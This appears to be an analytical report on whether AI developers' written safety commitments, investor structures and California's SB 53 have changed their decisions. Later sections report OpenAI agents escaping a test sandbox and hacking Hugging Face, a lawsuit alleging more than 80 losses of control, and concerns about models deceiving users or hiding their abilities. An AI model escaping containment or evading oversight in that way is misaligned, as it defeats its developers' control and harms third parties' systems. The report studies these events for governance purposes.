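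A shared standard would remove much of the excuse for these clauses. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. But the clauses apply to any careless rival, so even if these three companies agreed on a standard, they could still cite other developers as a reason to relax their commitments.

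### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which listed things it would not build. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

The principles seem to have influenced at least one large decision. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so it might not have won anyway.

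On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no particular product. Google DeepMind published the softer version of its pause promise the same day. Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

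The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved from banning military uses to seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026. Google's employees, the people most likely to defend its pledge, had lost influence by then. Their protests had ended a contract in 2018, but in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over its work for the Israeli government.

### Did only the cheap pledges last?

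The pledges that lasted were mostly inexpensive. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Most large developers still test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks, and California law now requires the biggest to publish one. Developers withdrew or weakened the promises to pause and the ban on weapons, which could have forced a company to give up its main product or a major customer.

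Developers sometimes neglected even pledges that were easy to keep. Mistral could have written a framework at very little expense. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that how hard a pledge is to keep can depend on timing, because a safety report takes little work to write, but waiting for it delays a model that is ready to launch.

At least one expensive restriction has held. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The boycott of ChatGPT that followed may have made up for part of the loss, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

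A pledge can fairly be called demanding if, when the company made it, keeping it could have meant giving up a product or a customer. Calling it demanding just because the company later dropped it would be circular. The pause promises and the weapons ban meet the fairer test, but a pause promise requires no sacrifice until a model comes close to the threshold. Google DeepMind's firm wording lasted less than nine months, and Meta's promise to stop lasted about fourteen. Neither company ever announced that a model had triggered its promise, so how long the promises lasted is little evidence of how strong they were.

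## Have written commitments changed how AI developers raise and spend money?

A promise to spend money is tested much sooner than a promise to pause, which may go untested for years because a model first has to become dangerous enough to trigger it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the researchers were soon asking for that computing power.

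### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI gave the work to a new team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the plan at the time as using 20% of the company's computing power, with the goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI had promised only 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", which excluded everything it would buy later.

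Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

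According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its capacity every year, 5% of the original amount would give the team 5 units a year. After one year, that would be only 1.7% of the company's 300 units, while a fifth of its capacity at that point would be 60 units. So a share of 1–2% could be a flagrant breach or could barely comply with the weakest reading. But the repeated refusals suggest that OpenAI's leaders had not reserved a fixed amount for the team under any reading.

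In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the pledge as at least 20% for AI safety over several years and did not tie it to the Superalignment team. Under that description, the company could count other teams' work, including making ChatGPT's answers less harmful, which it needed to do for its customers anyway.

The pledge may still have had some effect. Even 1% of a leading developer's computing power is a lot for a research team, and the team might have had less without the announcement. But chips were scarce and demand for ChatGPT was growing, so giving chips to the team left OpenAI with fewer for its products. When he left, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

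Unlike most researchers, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew what resources it was receiving, but they still could not get more. Their resignations drew attention to the shortfall too late to help the team. Fortune (2024) later named eight more safety researchers who had left. One of them, Todor Markov, stated in a court filing that OpenAI had used its Charter as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff.

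No leading developer appears to publish how much it spends on safety. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this. The percentage happens to match the old pledge, but it applies only to the monitored work. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add about 2% to the total.

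Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish figures for the money, staff and technology it gives the Safety and Security Committee, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year. Total safety spending would be harder to define, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

### The cap on investors' profits

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. OpenAI later reportedly agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it roughly every four years.

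OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain puts the value of those shares at close to $200 billion.

A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the old caps let all investors together take out $1 trillion, and the nonprofit now owns a quarter of the company, leaving out the extra shares it gets if the share price rises at least tenfold. If OpenAI is worth $800 billion, the nonprofit's shares are worth $200 billion, whereas it would have received nothing under the caps. At about $1.33 trillion, it gets the same amount either way. If OpenAI is worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit's shares are worth $1.25 trillion, but it would have received $4 trillion under the caps. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the scenario the caps were meant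 for, in which AGI makes OpenAI's owners extremely rich.

Investors reportedly made about $20 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 conditional on the company completing its restructuring by the end of that year. A $6.6 billion investment from October 2024 had a similar condition, with a later deadline.

These conditions are good evidence that the old structure affected OpenAI's fundraising, because investors would not have demanded the removal of rules that had no effect. But investors also disliked the nonprofit's control of the company, so it is unclear how much of the money depended on removing the profit cap. OpenAI had also raised many billions of dollars with the cap in place. The attorneys general could have objected to the cap's removal, but they allowed it and concentrated on safety and control.

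### The Foundation's $25 billion

When the restructuring was complete, the Foundation announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that $1 billion is less than 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation owns, while a private foundation of that size would legally have to pay out about 5%, or around $10 billion. The group found the slow pace surprising, given how soon Altman expects AGI.

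There are innocent explanations for the Foundation's pace of spending. It hired its first full-time staff only in March and still had no chief executive in September. Its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which are harder to sell than listed shares, and $1 billion is a minimum. The Foundation has not broken its commitment, but without a deadline it would be hard to show if it had. A large part of the money is also for medicine, so even spending all $25 billion would be little evidence of a commitment to AI safety.

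The Foundation could also end up paying for things the company would have paid for itself. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses.

### OpenAI's postponed share sale

In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public that year, and Sam Altman cited the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A sale could have raised a lot of money. Anthropic's share sale two months later raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News described as a record.

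Altman's reason is plausible, since a company with impatient public shareholders might find it harder to hold back a model. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait, including its heavy losses and California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It may not have given up much by waiting, because it was already reported to be planning a share sale "in 2027 or sooner", in the words of Not For Private Gain.

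No written commitment is known to have required the delay. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when making safety decisions, but the company has not published which decisions count as safety decisions. If the timing of a share sale counted as one, the rule would also restrict how the company raises money.

It is unclear whether staying private makes OpenAI safer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the openness expected of public companies could be as powerful as the special mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure.

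### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

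Anthropic's pitch to investors, which leaked a month later, had a different emphasis. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion and build a model ten times more capable than the best at the time. It argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

A dispute over what Anthropic had promised began in March 2024, when it released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some people who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders said they had understood that the company would not advance the state of the art in AI. Others replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise.

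The published text supports the second group. Anthropic stated a wish, applied it mainly to publishing research, and set no limit on how good its models could be. It also held Claude back in 2022, before it published the statement, so the statement cannot have caused that delay. But if Anthropic's leaders said more in private, some people may have joined or funded the company because of an assurance that outsiders could not check.

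Anthropic's plans for investors' money are now very different, whatever it meant in 2023. Mowshowitz concluded from the October 2026 version of its securities filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also read the filing as ruling out Anthropic slowing frontier AI development on its own. In November, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

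### Money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused to take Saudi money, citing national security. In a July 2025 memo that soon leaked, Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, but he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

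Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. Amodei had wanted to limit Gulf investors to a financial stake without control, which would partly address concerns about national security.

Anthropic had no published rule against Gulf money, so it could take the money without amending or breaking one. Seven months later it gave up its Pentagon contract to keep its written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Specific written wording may have made those limits harder to abandon. But the Gulf offered far more money than the Pentagon contract, and Anthropic's staff and customers may have cared more about how the military used Claude than about who owned some of its shares.

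### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic reminded investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their returns against other interests, including its public purpose. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the "real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

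Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for automated research. Shortly afterwards, the company reported that it had met the threshold.

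Such warnings probably make it a little easier to spend money on safety, because a shareholder who bought after reading them can hardly claim to be surprised by a delayed model. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, some shareholders may not expect expensive caution.

Some of Anthropic's promises show up in its accounts. The company matches donations that its employees make, and it recorded a non-cash expense of $2 billion for this in the third quarter of 2026. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but without the matching it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Employees know what the company has promised to match and would notice if it stopped, so they can defend this promise, whereas a promise to humanity has no such group behind it. The $2 billion is not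 safety spending, although some of the donations may go to safety groups.

According to the Associated Press, Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's May 2026 valuation, 5% of its shares would be worth about $48 billion.

### Do large spending commitments make it harder to pause?

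Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) drew attention to another kind of promise in the filing, the contracts Anthropic has signed. They are worth about $895 billion, almost all of them for computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of estimated payments outside that total. The cash figures below come from Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026), and the breakdown of the contracts comes from AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

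| Anthropic's obligations and resources | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Purchase and lease commitments | 895.4 |
| Part that Anthropic may be able to end, or that depends on conditions | 213.8 |
| Payments due in the year from 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | 17.0 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | 131 |
| Raised in the November share sale | 81.3 |

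Anthropic owes this money whether or not it trains a new model, so the bills alone do not make training more attractive than pausing. But pausing would be easier without them. A company that rents chips by the week can return them during a pause and save the rent. It is also in less danger if a pause reduces its revenue, because it has fewer payments to miss.

Short-term contracts for computing power give a developer more flexibility to pause, but they are expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter and told investors that this cost significantly more than computing power under its multi-year contracts. A developer that signs long contracts to save money makes a later pause more expensive, even if its safety policy stays the same.

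A company as rich as Anthropic can probably afford a short pause. Six weeks of the payments due in the coming year come to about $8 billion, or roughly 4% of Anthropic's cash in June and the proceeds of the share sale combined. During the pause, Anthropic could use its chips to serve customers or do safety research, and it would keep earning money from its existing models.

A two-year pause would be harder to afford. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895 billion in obligations by the end of 2030, an average of well over $100 billion a year after the first year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it needs to grow a great deal, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its growth had already slowed. If customers left for a rival's newer models during a long pause, even a very large reserve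 would run down quickly.

A company that can afford a pause may still not want one. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of Anthropic's pause promise with the company's value. The promise was in force when Anthropic was worth $4 billion and $183 billion, and Anthropic removed it at $380 billion. This fits the idea that a pause becomes less attractive as a company has more to lose. But Anthropic's models also became more capable over the same period, which brought the promise closer to applying. One company's history can't separate these two explanations.

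Finances alone do not easily explain the pauses of 2026. OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic, yet it was the first to announce a slowdown. Mowshowitz quoted a commentator who was surprised by this, having thought that most of the people very worried about losing control of AI had left OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack probably mattered more than either company's finances. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run after signing $895 billion of contracts, and its shares rose.

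All of these pauses lasted weeks, so they do not show what either company would do if safety required a year-long pause. A developer could keep a pause that long affordable by negotiating the right to defer payments during a safety pause. About a quarter of Anthropic's spending commitments already depend on conditions or come with a right to end them, but nobody has reported that a safety pause is one of those conditions or a ground for ending them.

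## What happens when a law holds developers to their own policies?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has allowed the state to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety policy. The threat of fines could make developers follow their policies more carefully, but it could also lead them to write weaker policies to reduce their legal risk.

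### How SB 53 works

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the penalties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A limit based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under it.

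Under the Act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards must follow. It gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to the framework, so on a literal reading, a company could weaken a rule and release a model before telling the public about the change.

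The reporting rules give developers less discretion. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. That would be hard to defend today if the model met the computing threshold. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public does not see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law.

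Employees who work on such risks get legal protection if they report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, including a breach of the company's own framework, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, such as a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

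Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the framework, up to $1 million per violation. A company might worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety policy than about the fine.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter on some points. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up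 to $3 million for repeat violations.

The dropped ban fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research centre, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. A law that mostly requires what the leading companies already do will probably change little at those companies, though it may bring slower ones up to the same standard.

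The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $800 million, based on its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles a pause promise, and it is backed by much larger fines than SB 53. But each developer writes its own criteria. The Commission sees each company's full framework and can challenge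 those criteria, while the public may see only a summary.

### What findings and recitals can do

SB 53 begins with a preamble of sixteen findings. The last says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. No later section requires due care, so the attorney general could not use the Act to fine a developer merely for being careless.

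In *People v. Canty* (2004), California's Supreme Court explained that judges may use such statements to interpret a law, but that the statements do not create rights or widen the law. The recitals at the start of EU laws have a similar status. The European Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the articles that follow.

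The findings could still matter in a close case. An operative clause in SB 53 requires courts to read the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the findings describe those purposes. They mention a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". If a developer published a framework too vague for anyone to tell whether it had been followed, the attorney general could cite that finding to argue that the framework did not comply. However, a judge could not use the finding to create a duty to pause.

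### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke its own published policy and therefore the law.

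OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were meant for models with both high cyber capabilities and the ability to work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have the second.

The attorney general is not known to have acted on the complaint, so the dispute remains unresolved. Before SB 53, it would have been only about whether OpenAI was keeping its word. Now an unclear sentence in a safety policy could lead to a lawsuit, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove it or move it to a document the law does not cover.

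### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

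| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest risk level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it reduces the risk to an acceptable level |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
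| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties where it thinks this is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | Responsible for assessing threats, thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations "as available and appropriate" |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
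| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No such exception |

Not For Private Gain called the newer document "watered-down" and criticised how it treats development, internal models, outside testing and the advisory group. The criticism is mostly fair. The newer text does say a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable, which could imply that development should otherwise stop. But that implication is much harder to enforce than the older document's explicit requirement to halt.

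The newer framework is stricter in other ways. It has no competitor clause, so it gives OpenAI no written excuse to lower its legal standard if a rival is careless. It also covers more kinds of risk, though OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory and most of its thresholds for loss of control are likely to change.

Astra shows how much it matters which framework a law enforces. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the framework that California can enforce describe the highest level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached this level. It had already slowed Astra's development in August, citing the Preparedness Framework, but the framework that California can enforce did not explicitly require a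 slowdown.

If only the newer framework counts, the attorney general would also struggle to use SB 53 against OpenAI's failure to specify Astra's safeguards in advance. He could argue that OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices, and that the newer one refers readers to the older for details on how OpenAI decides on releases. But OpenAI could answer that it publicly identified the newer one as the legal document.

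OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and followed at least part of it with Astra, so the law did not simply make the company less careful. OpenAI also did more than its newer legal framework requires. That framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo. Out of legal caution, OpenAI seems to have made legal commitments that require less than it does in practice. The danger is that it could later reduce its testing to the written minimum without breaking the law.

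### Did other developers narrow their policies?

Anthropic separated its voluntary policy from its legally required one before OpenAI did. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, argues that every major developer now keeps one policy that it can revise freely and another tied to the law, which is accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic.

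Anthropic had already chosen another document for legal purposes when it withdrew its pause promise in February 2026, so fear of fines under SB 53 is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. Google DeepMind had weakened its promise in February 2025, before the law existed.

Meta is a more plausible case of a developer weakening a commitment because of the law. It replaced "we will stop development" in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and a promise that strict would be awkward to defend in court. But Meta also broadened its framework in the same revision, and it had commercial reasons to avoid a promise to stop whether or not California could enforce it.

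So far, the evidence better supports the prediction that developers will write weaker commitments than the prediction that they will follow their commitments more strictly. That evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, the only developer here with two documents that can be compared so directly. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex may have prompted the newer framework, which appeared three months later, but OpenAI also needed a public summary for the EU before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

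How much SB 53 constrains developers could depend on how strictly California interprets it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while the government verifies their claims. It lists how detailed frameworks must be among the decisions the state still has to make. If the state required specific thresholds and consequences, developers would find it harder to comply with phrases like "as appropriate".

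### Why the July hack fell outside the law

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, in the state's view, the attack did not meet the law's threshold.

This is because a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and nobody has suggested that they did damage on that scale.

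A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, even if no one is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The July attack began during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that this exempted it, while a critic could reply that the company designed the test to measure hacking, not to make its models evade their developer. The critic would still have to show that the episode increased catastrophic risk.

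OpenAI's framework offers little help to an enforcer either. It mainly covers released models, and the agents were running on experimental ones. It does say that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. The attorney general could call the escape a breach of that sentence. OpenAI could reply that the sentence, which appears in a list of measures against untrustworthy staff, describes a default and does not guarantee that the isolation will hold.

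State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to put safety and security measures in place before they began training a large model, so it would have covered much more of the work that went wrong in July.

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, described OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

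The proposed definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which describes the attack on Hugging Face well. It would not obviously cover agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, as some did that summer, though the separate cybersecurity duty might.

OpenAI had reasons of its own to want the change. A duty to monitor models in training would impose on rivals some of the burdens OpenAI had already accepted after the hack. OpenAI had also proposed in June that the federal government adopt rules based on the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The rule would still be sensible despite OpenAI's commercial interest, because it would close a real gap.

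### California sues under older laws

Without waiting for an amendment, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November.

The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state can still sue under those laws because SB 53 adds to the duties in other laws and does not limit existing remedies. SB 53 might also apply indirectly, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

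According to the complaint, OpenAI misled its customers and the public by repeatedly saying that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out. It also assured them that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections during experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

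The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents does not show how serious they were. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and very limited descriptions of selected events.

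OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major developer had found. He described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His response addresses the charge that OpenAI was careless after July better than the charge that its earlier assurances were false. Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which again says that the company uses isolated test environments and close monitoring.

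Only part of the case depends on what OpenAI promised. A company that had published nothing about safety could still be a public nuisance if its experiments endangered other people's computers. The deception claims do depend on OpenAI's promises, because they treat safety statements like advertising for any other product. If these claims succeed, a developer could face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary policy that it had deliberately kept out of its SB 53 framework.

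But such a ruling could also discourage precise promises. Courts usually tolerate vague self-praise more than specific factual claims, so a developer that says it "takes safety seriously" faces much less legal risk than one that says it monitors every test. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's lawyers now have a strong reason to examine every factual statement in the new version.

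Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. With two defendants, it would take 200 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The total depends heavily on whether a court counts violations by misleading statement or by person misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged practices. Those sums could be much larger than the penalties.

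Of the remedies requested, binding orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public could most directly affect how OpenAI develops models. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to put particular forms of isolation and monitoring in place before running certain tests. OpenAI could not remove that requirement by editing its own policy.

### Have these laws delayed a release?

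No developer is known to have delayed a release because of SB 53 or the EU's Code, and New York's law is not yet in force. SB 53 does not itself prohibit any release, so it could delay one only if the developer's own framework called for a delay or the required risk summary was not ready. Outsiders would struggle to notice a delay of a few days to finish the summary.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra came closest, but the company attributed it to the voluntary framework. The subpoena came five days after OpenAI's second training pause began, so it can't have caused the pause, although Bonta's investigation was already under way. A developer whose lawyers fear a lawsuit might also hold back a model and say it did so for safety. Neither SB 53's published risk summaries nor its confidential incident reports would necessarily reveal the real reason.

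## How could one tell that a commitment changed a decision?

A late release is weak evidence that a written commitment had any effect, because developers delay models for many reasons. In a hypothetical example, a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a clause binds, meaning that the developer would act differently without it. If the clause binds, the next model has a 60% chance of coming out late. If it doesn't, that chance is still 40% because of bugs and other ordinary problems. A late release should then raise the researcher's estimate that the clause binds from 30% to only about 39%.

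In 100 such cases, the clause would bind in 30. The model would be late in 18 of those 30 cases and in 28 of the other 70. The clause would bind in only 18 of those 46 delays, so one delay raises the researcher's estimate that it binds from 30% to just 39%. Three delays would raise it to 59% if each were independent evidence, but delays often share a cause, as some of OpenAI's did after its models hacked Hugging Face.

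The researcher would learn more from evidence that is fairly common when a clause binds and rare when it doesn't.

### Tracing one decision through dated documents

A researcher with access to a company's files can try process tracing, checking the evidence from a single case against rival explanations. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a guide for programme evaluators, lists four kinds of test.

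In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. If a failed safety test delayed a model, managers must have known about the failure before they decided to delay it. Confirming that they knew only weakly supports the explanation, because they probably would have known even if they delayed the model for another reason. But if they learned of the failure a week after the decision, the explanation is almost certainly wrong.

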